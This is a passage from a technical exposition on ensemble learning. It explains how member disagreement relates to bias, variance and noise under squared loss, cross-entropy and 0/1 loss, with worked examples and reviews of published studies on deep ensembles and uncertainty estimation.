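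Separating those requires different kinds of repetition. Recording many deliveries with the same information at dispatch would show the noise. Retraining the whole ensemble on fresh batches of records would show how much its mean moves, and from that one could work out the shared variance. The remaining error would be the bias.

### Bagged trees on California house prices

Wood and colleagues used repeated training in this way to measure the terms of their decomposition. In one experiment, they predicted California house prices with bagged regression trees. A regression tree sorts inputs into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts a number for each group. Each tree was trained on its own resample and used at most eight questions to sort any input. They increased the number of trees while keeping everything else fixed.

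The expected error fell as the ensemble grew. The average bias and the average variance stayed constant, and a rise in diversity accounted for the whole improvement. This is a good illustration but a weak test, because a new tree produced by the same procedure has the same expected bias and variance as the others. Neither average could have changed except by chance, so only diversity could change. According to the formula for equally correlated members, diversity should reach half its limit with two trees, 90% with ten and about 97% with thirty.

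When something other than the number of trees changes, diversity no longer fully explains the change in error. In another experiment, Wood and colleagues fixed the ensemble at ten trees and let the trees grow deeper. Bias, variance and diversity all changed, so explaining the result requires all three.

They also compared the mean squared errors of three ensembles, each with thirty trees, and a single tree:

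| Predictor | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single tree, at most eight levels | 0.47 |
| Bagged trees, at most eight levels | 0.35 |
| Bagged trees, unlimited depth | 0.30 |
| Random forest | 0.28 |

If the single tree is about as accurate as one member of the first ensemble, averaging reduced an error of 0.47 by 0.12, so about 26% of the error appeared as disagreement. A member trained on a resample may well be somewhat less accurate than a tree trained on all the data, which would make the share higher.

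The random forest, a variant of bagging, considers only a random selection of the input variables each time it chooses a question for a tree. Its trees have the highest average variance of the three ensembles, but the randomness also lets diversity rise further. In this experiment, the additional diversity more than offset the additional variance. The opposite happened in the example with s² = 10, because the correlation stayed at 0.2 and the shared variance doubled. Extra randomness adds far less to the ensemble's error if each member gets it independently.

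Wood and colleagues put the average bias of unlimited-depth trees at about 0.28. They observe that in large ensembles this is almost the whole error, because diversity has essentially cancelled the variance. They calculated the average bias from the recorded prices, not from the best possible predictions, so it includes noise. We therefore can't tell how much of the 0.28 a better kind of model could have avoided.

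Their procedure probably also counts some shared variance as bias. In each trial they drew a random 90% of the same training data, took the trees' resamples from that portion, and then averaged each member's predictions over the trials to estimate its expected prediction. Any two such portions share at least eight-ninths of their examples. If the full data set contained a few misleading prices for one district, nearly every trial would include most of them, and the trees would repeat roughly the same mistake each time. The mistake is variance, because it would not persist if each trial used entirely new data. But it hardly changes across these trials, so the procedure counts it in the average bias and underestimates the shared variance.

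The theorem guarantees only that diversity can't exceed the average variance. How close it comes depends on r, so the more general claim in the same passage, that diversity cancels the variance in this way whenever all the members belong to one model family, doesn't always hold. The parcel models all belong to one family, but because they train on the same batch of records, their diversity never exceeds 4 out of a variance of 5, however many models there are.

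## What the members share and what differs between them

The five parcel models all train on the same batch of records, so the day this batch adds to or subtracts from their forecasts doesn't show up as disagreement. If each model trained on its own batch, this error would vary between models and show up. Whether an error is visible as disagreement therefore depends partly on what is drawn separately for each member, and so does whether it counts as bias or variance.

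Suppose a depot records the wrong delivery dates for one district in one batch out of five, and any model trained on such a batch forecasts four days too few there. If there are no other sources of error, a model's expected squared error for that district is 0.2 · 16 = 3.2. Averaged over many batches, its forecast is 0.8 days too low, so 0.64 of the 3.2 is squared bias and the other 2.56 is variance.

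If all members train on the same batch and differ only in their seeds, either all of them make the mistake or none does. They agree either way, so the 2.56 is shared variance. If each member has independently collected records, about a fifth of the members make the mistake and disagree with the rest. The 2.56 is then separate variance, and in a large ensemble 80% of the error appears as disagreement. But if every depot makes the same mistake, perhaps because the form is ambiguous, all forecasts are four days too low, even with new records for each member. The whole error is then bias.

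| Training records | Squared bias | Shared variance | Separate variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One batch for all members, faulty one time in five | 0.64 | 2.56 | 0 |
| A separate batch for each member, each faulty one time in five | 0.64 | 0 | 2.56 |
| Every batch faulty | 16 | 0 | 0 |

If we treat the faulty batch in the first case as fixed and average only over seeds, each model's expected forecast is four days too low, so the squared bias is 16 and the variance is zero. This description and the earlier one are both correct, because bias depends on which draws we average over. The disagreement among members is zero under both.

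Bagging falls in between. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the original records, so one misdated parcel will be missing from some members' data and can produce disagreement. If all the records for the district are wrong, every resample that covers the district repeats the mistake.

### Seed variance and data variance

The law of total variance splits a member's variance exactly into a part due to the seed and a part due to the data:

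Var(f) = E_data[Var_seed(f)] + Var_data(E_seed[f]).

The seed variance is the variance of the predictions of many models trained on the same data set with different seeds, averaged over data sets. The data variance is found by averaging the predictions over seeds for each data set, then taking the variance of those averages across data sets. For the parcel models, the seed variance is 4 and the data variance is 1, which add up to the s² of 5.

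If the members share their data but have independent seeds, only the data can make two of them deviate together. Their covariance, rs², is therefore the data variance, and the (1 − r)s² in the visible-share formula is the seed variance. In such ensembles, r is the fraction of the total variance that comes from the data, which is 1/5 for the parcels.

### Ten networks compared with two hundred

*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) makes this comparison for deep ensembles, which are sets of neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. People often use the disagreement among these networks to estimate epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what the right prediction is, as opposed to aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise in the data.

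The main test was an artificial task with one input, x, between 0 and 1. The true function is sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)), which is hard to learn below x = 0.4, where it goes through more than seven full oscillations, and easy to learn above that, where it changes slowly. The noise variance is x⁴, which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, so the hard part of the function is almost free of noise. Each network had four hidden layers of 100 units and output a prediction and an estimate of the noise variance.

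The ensemble consisted of ten networks trained on one data set. For comparison, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 data sets from the known function and trained ten networks on each, so the variance across these 200 networks includes both the part due to the seed and the part due to the data. The table gives averages over the test inputs.

| Training examples | Variance of the reference networks | Disagreement in the ensemble | Ratio |
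|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.007 | 17% |
| 500 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 31% |

The ensemble's disagreement clearly misses much of the variance, though the ratios are rough because the ensemble's values varied a good deal between repeated runs. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the gap to variance from the data, which the disagreement leaves out. When they removed the data part from the reference, the reference came much closer to the ensemble's disagreement.

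Data variance may not explain the whole gap, however. In the paper's plot, the seed variance is larger than the data variance at almost every input. An ensemble that captured all of the seed variance should then have reached more than half of the total variance, unless a few inputs with very large data variance dominate the average. The training also differed, since the reference networks made 500 passes over their data, while the ensembles made 50, 250 or 500.

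Resampling didn't recover the missing part either. When each network trained on a random resample with 60% of the data, the ensembles had a disagreement of 0.006 with 100 examples and 0.003 with 500, slightly less than the ordinary ensembles. A resample can contain only examples already in the data set, so it is an imperfect substitute for new data.

With real data, researchers usually can't draw new data sets at will. Jiménez and colleagues approximated repeated draws by splitting a large data set into 100 separate parts of 12,067 examples each and training five networks on each part. They report the same problems in this experiment.

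### Bias that looks like noise

In addition to the missing variance, the ensemble's predictions were systematically wrong on the left side of the artificial task, but the ten networks agreed with one another there. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the error to regularisation, the set of techniques that stop a network from following its training data too closely. More training data reduced the networks' disagreement further, but they could remain wrong in the same places.

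The reported averages indicate roughly how large this bias is. With 100 examples, the ensemble's predictions deviated from the true function by 0.147 on average. The average squared deviation must therefore be at least 0.147², or 0.022, which is about three times the disagreement of 0.007. With 500 examples, the same calculation gives at least 0.010, compared with a disagreement of 0.004.

The bias did turn up elsewhere, in the networks' estimates of the noise. To learn the noise variance u along with the prediction, such a network minimises

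(y − f)²/(2u) + (ln u)/2,

averaged over the training examples. If A is the average squared miss near some input, the value of u that minimises this is A itself. But A includes the squared distance between the prediction and the true function as well as the noise. For parcels with a true noise variance of 1 and a forecast that is two days off, the network would learn a noise variance of 1 + 4 = 5. In the artificial task, the networks estimated substantial noise on the left side, where there was almost none, and this persisted with more data.

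A user who adds the estimated noise to the disagreement may therefore get a reasonable idea of the total error, but would wrongly conclude that no model could predict these outcomes better. A bias common to all members still can't appear in their disagreement. The network can absorb it into the noise estimate only because training supplies the labels.

Jiménez and colleagues conclude that current methods of estimating epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete. They are right about the bias, since none of these methods has access to the true function. But their claim that all the methods they tested underestimate the variance doesn't fit their own results. With 100 examples, three approximations to Bayesian neural networks, which use a probability distribution over a network's weights, gave average variances of 0.079, 2.131 and 4.211, all above the reference value of 0.041. Jiménez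 and colleagues plausibly take these high values as a sign that the methods failed to learn the function, but the values are still overestimates.

They also discuss approaches that don't rely on disagreement:

- Some methods measure how far an input is from the training data. This can reveal unfamiliar inputs, but not a systematic error on familiar ones.
- Others train an additional model to predict the main model's errors on examples that it hasn't seen. Such a model can detect bias, but someone has to train and maintain it.
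- Credal sets represent uncertainty by a whole set of probability distributions instead of a distribution over them. They are more expressive but hard to compute with.
- Conformal prediction produces a range of answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, whatever the underlying model. It doesn't separate noise from other errors.

Error prediction and conformal prediction can both account for bias, and both need labelled examples that the main model did not train on. For the same reason, Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for bias separately, with held-out labels or expert knowledge. They also recommend treating an estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound on the removable uncertainty, although disagreement between networks is not always a valid lower bound.

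### Disagreement left over from the starting weights

Suppose a linear model has two inputs and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its only training example has inputs (1, 0) and target 3. Training changes w₁ to 3 but never changes w₂, because the second input is zero. For a new input of (1, 1), the model therefore predicts 3 plus w₂'s random starting value. If the starting weights have standard deviation α, the variance among the predictions of M such models will average α²(1 − 1/M). Whoever trains the models chooses α, and so can make this disagreement larger or smaller.

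Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves the general version. The proof assumes a linear model with more inputs than training examples, and targets without noise. The model is trained by gradient descent on the squared error, in infinitely small steps, until it fits the data perfectly. Its starting weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation α. The members' predictions at an input x then have variance α²‖Px‖², where Px is the part of x that no linear combination of the training inputs can reproduce. In the example, Px is (0, 1).

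Young compares the ensemble's disagreement with the uncertainty of an ideal Bayesian observer. If the true weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, the observer's variance is τ²‖Px‖². The ensemble's disagreement is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², which can be very large or very small. In an experiment with 60 inputs, 20 training examples and ensembles of 256 members, the measured variances matched the formula with a median relative error of 1.9% over a wide range of α.

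The disagreement is still part of the members' actual error, as the ambiguity identity requires. In the small example, a member's error at (1, 1) is its starting value of w₂ minus the true value. The expected square of this is α² + τ², of which α² is disagreement. In a large ensemble the starting values average out to zero, which leaves an ensemble error of τ². The visible share is therefore α²/(α² + τ²):

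| Starting scale | Average member error | Visible share | Error of a large ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = τ/3 | 1.11 τ² | 10% | τ² |
| α = τ | 2 τ² | 50% | τ² |
| α = 3τ | 10 τ² | 90% | τ² |

Raising the starting scale makes a much larger share of the error show up as disagreement among the members, but only because it adds error that averaging removes. A large ensemble's combined prediction is equally accurate in all three cases.

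It's unclear how far this result carries over to deep networks. Young considers fitting one fixed data set perfectly the closest case to an ordinary deep ensemble, but both the proof and the experiment concern linear models. Deep networks change their internal features during training, and their developers tune the starting scale and often stop training early. The result shows that disagreement can reflect an arbitrary setting, but it doesn't establish how much of the disagreement in a real deep ensemble does.

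Young also covers the opposite case, in which there is a single best predictor and training reliably finds it. All members then converge to the same function, as least-squares models do when they have one solution. In Young's experiment, the training data contained no information about a hidden fact that determined most of the answer at a new kind of input. Eight small networks learned to make the same uncertain predictions. As training continued, a standard measure of their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035, although the uncertainty it was meant to estimate stayed at 0.368.

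### Mixing model families

Members of the same model class can also agree because they share the same limitations. Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, describe a road that splits to the left and right. A model that assumes a single bell-shaped distribution of steering angles will predict an angle between the two branches. Models retrained from other starting weights make the same assumption, so they may all agree on that angle. Researchers differ on whether such misspecification counts as epistemic uncertainty, and Kato and colleagues point out that this makes published estimates hard to compare. Under either definition, disagreement within an ensemble built from a single class of model doesn't capture the misspecification.

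Adding a different kind of model can make some of this bias visible. Wood and colleagues call the relevant quantity disparity. For squared loss, it is the mean squared distance of the members' expected predictions from the average of those expected predictions. They prove that

squared bias of the ensemble = average squared bias − disparity.

This is the ambiguity identity again, applied to the members' expected predictions instead of their actual ones. If two models have biases of +3 and −1, their average squared bias is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. Their mean bias is +1, so the ensemble's squared bias is 1, and the disparity is the difference, 5 − 1 = 4. If the biases are +3 and +1, the average squared bias is also 5, but the mean bias is +2, so the ensemble's squared bias is 4 and the disparity is 1.

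| Biases | Average squared bias | Squared bias of the ensemble | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 and −1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| +3 and +1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| +3 and +3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Disparity adds directly to the disagreement. For members with equal variances and correlations, diversity becomes

disparity + (1 − 1/M)(1 − r)s².

The disparity is zero when all members are of the same kind, so the formula reduces to the earlier one. If the members are of different kinds, part of their disagreement comes from bias.

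Whether that part is called bias or variance again depends on whether the members are treated as fixed or as randomly drawn, though their predictions and errors are the same in both cases. If the two models are fixed, they have biases of +3 and −1. If each member is a random pick from these two model families, its expected prediction is 1 too high, and the difference between families contributes a variance of 4.

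A mixed ensemble with sufficiently different members has a lower squared bias than its members have on average, but not necessarily a lower one than its best member. Wood and colleagues' statement that such an ensemble always has less bias than its members do is true only in the first sense. With biases of +3 and +1, the ensemble's squared bias is 4, while the better model's is 1. Even with +3 and −1, the ensemble's squared bias only equals the better model's.

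Disparity also depends only on how far apart the biases are. Models with biases of +13 and +9 have the same disparity as models with +3 and −1, but their ensemble has a squared bias of 121 instead of 1. So adding a new model family reveals bias only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the other models. A different name or developer doesn't guarantee that difference. Zerhoudi's four model families, for example, had a large shared error.

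### Training members to disagree

If disagreement is useful, it may seem sensible to train for more of it. Negative correlation learning, which penalises members for making similar errors, came from research on evolutionary computation. Brown and Wyatt (2003), in *The Use of the Ambiguity Decomposition in Neural Network Ensemble Learning Methods*, showed that, without one of its original assumptions, the method uses the ambiguity identity, and they reported significant reductions in error. Its objective, the average member error minus κ times the ambiguity, therefore equals

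ensemble error + (1 − κ) · ambiguity.

When κ is below 1, spreading the members apart without changing their mean makes the objective worse. At κ = 1 it makes no difference, and above 1 it always improves the objective.

Suppose the truth is 12 and two members both predict 11. The ensemble error is 1 and there is no disagreement. If one member moves to 6 and the other to 16, their mean and the ensemble error stay the same. But the ambiguity is now 25 and the average member error is 26, so 96% of the average member error appears as disagreement. This disagreement consists entirely of new error that cancels in the mean, and none of the original error has become visible. With κ = 1.2, the objective would fall from 1 to −4, and it would keep falling as the members moved further apart. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) proves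 that every κ above 1 has this defect for a very broad class of losses.

Jeffares and colleagues found that joint training already does worse than separate training at κ = 1, where the objective is the ensemble's own error. On ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, training each network separately gave the more accurate ensemble for all eight network designs, by 4 to 14 percentage points. With five ResNet-18 networks, for example, accuracy was 68.1% with separate training and 62.7% with joint training. Earlier and concurrent work also found joint training to be worse.

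Jeffares and colleagues explain this by what they call learner collusion, in which members shift their predictions in opposite directions so that the shifts cancel in the mean. The name suggests intention, but gradient descent can produce such shifts simply because the objective doesn't penalise them. They looked for three signs of it in ensembles trained on four regression data sets:

- Disagreement on test data was low for most values of κ but rose steeply as κ approached 1, often to well above the ensemble's own error.
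- Constant offsets accounted for about half of the disagreement at κ = 1. To measure this, they subtracted from each member its average difference from the ensemble, which leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged.
- Removing some of the members at random raised the error much more when κ was close to 1. In the example with predictions of 6 and 16, losing the 16 would raise the squared error from 1 to 36.

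This is good evidence that joint training inflates disagreement, but the evidence that this inflation causes the lower accuracy is less direct. Jointly trained ensembles showed a larger gap between training and test loss on two smaller image benchmarks, which suggests overfitting. But on one of the four regression data sets, the additional disagreement had little effect on the test error. The problem appeared mainly near κ = 1, so Jeffares and colleagues consider partly joint training a possible direction for further work.

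Members can also disagree more simply because they are weaker. In an experiment by Wood and colleagues on recognising handwritten digits, ensembles of networks with 20 hidden units had much higher diversity than ensembles of networks with 100. The larger networks still made better ensembles because their average bias and variance were lower. Wood and colleagues therefore argue against maximising diversity for its own sake.

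The test for constant offsets uses only predictions, so it doesn't require labels. But it can't distinguish offsets that training added from differences in bias between model families. If two models have biases of +3 and −1 on every input, their average differences from the ensemble are +2 and −2. Subtracting these differences removes all 4 units of disparity and leaves both models with a bias of +1, so the ensemble's error doesn't change.

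## Noise and disagreement in probability forecasts

The parcel models each forecast a number of days, but many predictors give probabilities instead. A weather service puts the chance of rain at 70%, and a digit classifier assigns a probability to each of the ten digits. Squared loss still works if we count an event as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, and the ambiguity identity still holds. But most classifiers and language models train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 if the event happens and 2.30 if it doesn't.

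If the event is random, with true probabilities p, a forecast q has an expected cross-entropy of

−Σ p_c ln q_c = H(p) + K(p‖q),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes c. The entropy of the event, H(p) = −Σ p_c ln p_c, doesn't depend on the forecast, so it is the noise. K(p‖q) = Σ p_c ln(p_c/q_c) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the forecast equals the true probabilities and positive otherwise. It corresponds to the squared distance from the best prediction under squared loss, except that it isn't symmetric: K(p‖q) and K(q‖p) generally differ.

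### Combining forecasts of 0.70 and 0.97

To illustrate combining probabilities, Wood and colleagues use two members that give an event probabilities of 0.70 and 0.97. The members' average loss is 0.194 if the event happens and 2.355 if it doesn't. Their disagreement is measurable without a label only if combining the two forecasts reduces both losses by the same amount.

The normalised geometric mean can combine two forecasts that give an event probabilities of 0.70 and 0.97. The geometric mean of the two probabilities is √(0.70 · 0.97) = 0.824 for the event and √(0.30 · 0.03) = 0.095 for its absence. These add up to Z = 0.919. Dividing both by Z makes them sum to 1 and gives a combined forecast of 0.897 for the event and 0.103 against it.

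The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms. Before the rescaling, the combined loss therefore equals the members' average loss exactly, whichever outcome occurs. The rescaling multiplies both probabilities by 1/Z = 1.088, which lowers the loss by ln 1.088 = 0.085 in either case. So

ensemble loss = average member loss − ln(1/Z).

Z depends only on the forecasts. It is at most 1, because a geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean, and it equals 1 only if all members give the same forecast. *Information from coincidences* (2026) shows, in a more general setting, that ln(1/Z) is the average divergence K(q̄‖q_i) between the combined forecast q̄ and each member's forecast q_i. This makes ln(1/Z) the counterpart of the ambiguity.

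The arithmetic mean of the two forecasts, 0.835, behaves differently:

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Average member loss | 0.194 | 2.355 |
| Gain from the geometric mean | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Loss of the geometric mean | 0.109 | 2.27 |
| Gain from the arithmetic mean | 0.013 | 0.55 |
| Loss of the arithmetic mean | 0.180 | 1.80 |

The gain from the arithmetic mean is the logarithm of the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the unscaled geometric mean, both taken for the outcome that occurs. That ratio is 0.835/0.824 if the event happens and 0.165/0.095 if it doesn't. Wood and colleagues prove that the gain is never negative, so averaging probabilities can't do worse than the members do on average. They don't call this gain diversity, because it depends on the label.

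The geometric mean is not always the better forecast. In the example, it has the lower expected loss only if the event's true probability is above about 87%. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, it is equivalent to averaging the members' log-odds, so a very confident member has a strong influence on it. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), the geometric combination of 0.001 and 0.5 is about 0.03, while the arithmetic mean would be 0.25. The confident member's influence improves the forecast if its confidence is justified and harms it otherwise.

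Averaging probabilities still gives a label-free identity if they are scored with squared loss. For forecasts of 0.70 and 0.97, the ambiguity is then 0.018 whichever outcome occurs. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) describes the general pattern, which pairs squared distance with the arithmetic mean and Kullback-Leibler divergence with the geometric mean. *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) also states a label-free identity for the arithmetic mean, using Kullback-Leibler divergence with its arguments reversed, so that the forecast comes first and the truth second. The reversed divergence can't score forecasts of single events, because it is infinite whenever a forecast gives any probability to an outcome that didn't happen.

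Few other losses can be decomposed this way. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, considers continuous losses that are zero only when the prediction equals the target. He proves that only Bregman divergences, and losses that become one after an invertible change of variables, have an expected loss equal to the sum of noise, bias and a variance that does not depend on the labels. This rules out absolute error and 0/1 loss.

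### How much of the loss is noise

Suppose that the event in the example has a true probability of 0.8. The members' average expected loss is then 0.626, which consists of

- 0.500 of noise, the entropy of an event with probability 0.8;
- 0.041 for the distance between the combined forecast and the true probability;
- 0.085 of disagreement.

Disagreement makes up 14% of the loss and 67% of the part of the loss that better forecasts could have avoided. As with squared loss, the forecasts alone don't determine either percentage.

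Wood and colleagues also give a version for randomly trained members. As with squared loss, expected cross-entropy equals noise plus average bias plus average variance minus diversity, but a member's central prediction is the normalised geometric mean of the forecasts it might have made. Diversity is the expected value of ln(1/Z). When all members are of the same kind, diversity again can't exceed the average variance.

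### The entropy split

Researchers who study uncertainty often use a different decomposition, which contains no outcome at all. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) attributes it to Depeweg and colleagues. If p_i is member i's forecast and p̄ is the arithmetic mean of the forecasts, then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_i) + (1/M) Σ K(p_i‖p̄).

The left side is the total uncertainty, and the right side is the members' average uncertainty plus their disagreement. The disagreement term is also called mutual information, because if we pick a member at random and draw an outcome from its forecast, the term measures how much information the outcome gives about which member we picked. If all members give the same forecast, the outcome gives no such information.

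The average uncertainty is usually interpreted as aleatoric (noise) and the disagreement as epistemic (ignorance that more data could remedy). Three cases test this interpretation. In the first, all members forecast 0.5 for a fair coin. In the second, half forecast 0.9 and half 0.1. In the third, all forecast 0.9 for "yes" on a question whose settled answer is "no". Values are in bits, where one bit is the entropy of a fair coin.

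| Forecasts | Total uncertainty | Average uncertainty | Disagreement | Loss of the mean forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5, fair coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half 0.9, half 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1 |
| All 0.9, answer is no | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 3.32 |

For the coin, the split correctly counts all the uncertainty as noise, and the members have nothing more to learn. When half the members predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, their mean is also 0.5, so the total uncertainty is the same as for the coin. But their disagreement shows that at least half of them must be far off, because no true probability is close to both 0.9 and 0.1.

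The unanimous wrong forecasts look the safest of the three because they have the lowest total uncertainty and no disagreement. Both measures would be the same if the answer were "yes". A user who sends the most uncertain questions to a human checker would send this question last, whether they sort by total uncertainty or by disagreement.

This is because entropy is the loss we would expect if the forecast were correct. A correct forecast of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits nine times out of ten and 3.32 bits one time in ten, for an average of 0.47 bits. If the forecast is wrong, the actual loss can differ from the entropy, and here it is seven times as large. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) therefore insist on keeping a model's uncertainty separate from its performance and warn that uncertainty alone is not a reliable sign of whether to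 trust a model.

### Objections to calling the terms noise and ignorance

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics of the split but dispute the usual names for its terms.

They object that the average uncertainty of the members is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true noise. If half the members forecast 0.9 and half 0.1 for a fair coin, the average uncertainty is 0.47 bits, although the noise is 1. If all members forecast 0.5 for an event that always happens, it is 1 bit, although there is no noise. (A network that estimates noise under squared loss can make the same mistake, as described earlier.)

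Their experiments show how large the error can be. They trained ensembles of ten networks on growing portions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. More training data can't change how ambiguous the test photographs are. Yet the average uncertainty, which the split attributes to noise, fell from 0.71 with 1% of the training data to 0.05 with all of it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the 0.71 therefore can't have been noise. Disagreement also fell, from 0.23 to 0.07.

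The division between the terms also depends heavily on how one builds the ensemble. Wimmer and colleagues compared an ensemble of separately trained networks with a Laplace approximation, which trains one network and draws the other members from a bell-shaped distribution around it. They tested both on handwritten digits at 5% of the original resolution, where almost nothing of the digit remains:

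| | Total uncertainty | Average uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten trained networks | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

Both methods gave high uncertainty for these hard-to-classify images. But under the usual interpretation, nearly all of that uncertainty was noise for the trained networks, while more than half was ignorance for the Laplace approximation.

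Disagreement also differs from ignorance. Suppose a learner knows nothing about an event and considers every probability between 0 and 1 equally plausible. Its 1 bit of total uncertainty splits into 0.72 bits of average uncertainty and only 0.28 bits of disagreement. A learner that puts half its belief on a probability of exactly 0 and half on exactly 1 knows more, because it knows the outcome is not random, yet its disagreement is 1 bit, the maximum. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses. That is a serious objection to using it to measure ignorance, but not to using it to measure how far the members' forecasts differ.

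Oddly, the disagreement also changes when all forecasts shift by the same amount. It is 0.04 bits for forecasts spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.07 bits for those spread evenly between 0.6 and 1. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) addresses these criticisms with measures based on variance. The variance of the forecasts is the same for both ranges, but it is still zero when all members give the same wrong forecast, so it doesn't help detect shared errors.

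Wimmer and colleagues also doubt that ignorance and noise should add up to total uncertainty. A learner with no data should have maximum total uncertainty and maximum ignorance. If the two maximums are equal, the noise comes out as zero, even if the event is as random as a coin toss. They suggest that the difference between total uncertainty and ignorance is at best a lower bound on the noise.

Bickford Smith and colleagues treat the average uncertainty as an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data, and the disagreement as an estimate of the uncertainty that would go away. With few training examples, these estimates can be far off even for very simple models. Choosing which examples to label next by disagreement still produced better models than choosing those with the highest total uncertainty, even though disagreement was generally the worse estimate of the long-run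 reduction in uncertainty. They suggest that disagreement works because it tracks what the model would learn from the next label, which matters more when each round adds only a few labels.

### Random outcomes, wrong training labels and wrong test labels

People use "noise" for three different things, which affect disagreement in different ways.

The noise in the decomposition comes from random outcomes, such as tosses of a fair coin. It raises the average uncertainty but doesn't make well-trained members disagree.

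Suppose the true answer to a certain kind of question is always "yes", with no randomness, but random clerical errors turn 20% of the training labels into "no". Members that average over many similar examples will all forecast 0.8, so their average uncertainty is 0.72 bits and their disagreement is zero. If each member instead has its own records and copies the label of the most similar example, about four in five members forecast 1 and the rest forecast 0. Each member is certain, so the average uncertainty is zero and the disagreement is 0.72 bits. The mean forecast is 0.8 in both ensembles, but the effect of the clerical errors appears entirely as average uncertainty in the first, where it looks like noise, and entirely as disagreement in the second, where it looks like ignorance.

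Wimmer and colleagues tested this with an artificial task that had two input variables and four classes. They randomly changed between 1% and 75% of the labels, then trained a random forest and an ensemble of ten small neural networks, resampling the data for each member. Average uncertainty rose in both. Disagreement rose slightly in the forest but stayed close to zero in the networks, even at 75%. This is probably because trees with up to ten levels can isolate individual mislabelled examples, which differ between resamples, whereas a network with ten hidden units mostly smooths over them.

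Wrong test labels change the measured error but not the forecasts. Suppose every member gives the right answer a probability of 0.97, but 2% of the test labels are wrong. The average cross-entropy would be 0.030 with correct labels, but it is 0.100 with the faulty ones, and 70% of that comes from the wrong labels. The disagreement is zero in both cases. In general, labels that count correct answers as wrong raise the average member error without changing the disagreement, so the visible share comes out too low. Wrong labels can also have the opposite effect, because if the person who labelled the test made the same mistake as the members, their shared error counts as a correct answer.

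Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that the reference used to evaluate a model, whether a human expert, a sensor or a computer program, can be imperfect. If confident members agree with one another but not with the label, either they share an error or the label is wrong. The forecasts and the label aren't enough to tell which, so someone has to check the answer independently.

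## Right-or-wrong answers: which errors draw a dissent

Under squared loss, any disagreement among the members makes the error of their mean prediction lower than their average error. Disagreement doesn't guarantee this for a majority vote, because the majority can outvote members who are right as well as members who are wrong.

Suppose three members answer A, A and B, so the vote is A. If the right answer is A, a third of the members are wrong and the vote is right, so voting lowers the error from 1/3 to 0. If the right answer is B, two thirds of the members are wrong and so is the vote, so voting raises the error from 2/3 to 1. As with absolute error, the effect of voting on the error depends on the right answer as well as on the members' answers.

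Wood and colleagues prove that every other rule for combining answers has the same problem as voting. For 0/1 loss, the difference between the average member error and the ensemble error depends on the label, whatever the rule (Theorem 10). Their proof uses members who split 60 to 40, and the split of A, A and B works the same way. Any rule has to return some answer for that split, and the table gives this difference for each possible answer, including C, which no member gave.

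| Combined answer | Saving if A is right | Saving if B is right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| B | −2/3 | 2/3 |
| C | −2/3 | −1/3 |

The two savings differ in every row. A rule that returns a randomly chosen member's answer would be an exception to the theorem because its expected error always equals the average member error, but for the same reason, combining the answers this way does not reduce expected error.

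When there are two possible answers and the majority decides, the vote's error differs from the average member error by the share of members in the minority. The label determines only whether the vote's error is lower or higher. It is lower when the vote is right, because the vote corrects the minority's errors, and higher when the vote is wrong, because it discards the minority's right answers. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2017) derive an equivalent formula in *Generalized Ambiguity Decompositions for Classification* and trace the distinction to Brown and Kuncheva (2010), who called helpful disagreement "good" diversity and harmful disagreement "bad" diversity. Averaged over many inputs, the vote's error equals the average member error minus the good diversity plus the bad.

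Wood and colleagues instead use the diversity-effect, which is the average member error minus the ensemble error. Measuring it requires labels, and it is negative if the vote does worse than the average member. In their experiment with handwritten digits, a random forest started out worse than bagged trees but overtook them as both ensembles grew and the forest's diversity-effect increased.

### Half the disagreement plus the shared errors

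Although disagreement can't give the saving from a vote, it does give an exact part of the average member error when there are only two possible answers. The result comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which derives guarantees, at a chosen level of confidence, for the errors of predictors that someone has selected or weighted using training data. Lacasse, Laviolette and colleagues (2006), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for the Risk of the Majority Vote*, showed that

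average member error = ½ · disagreement rate + joint error.

The disagreement rate is the chance that two randomly chosen members give different answers, and the joint error is the chance that both are wrong.

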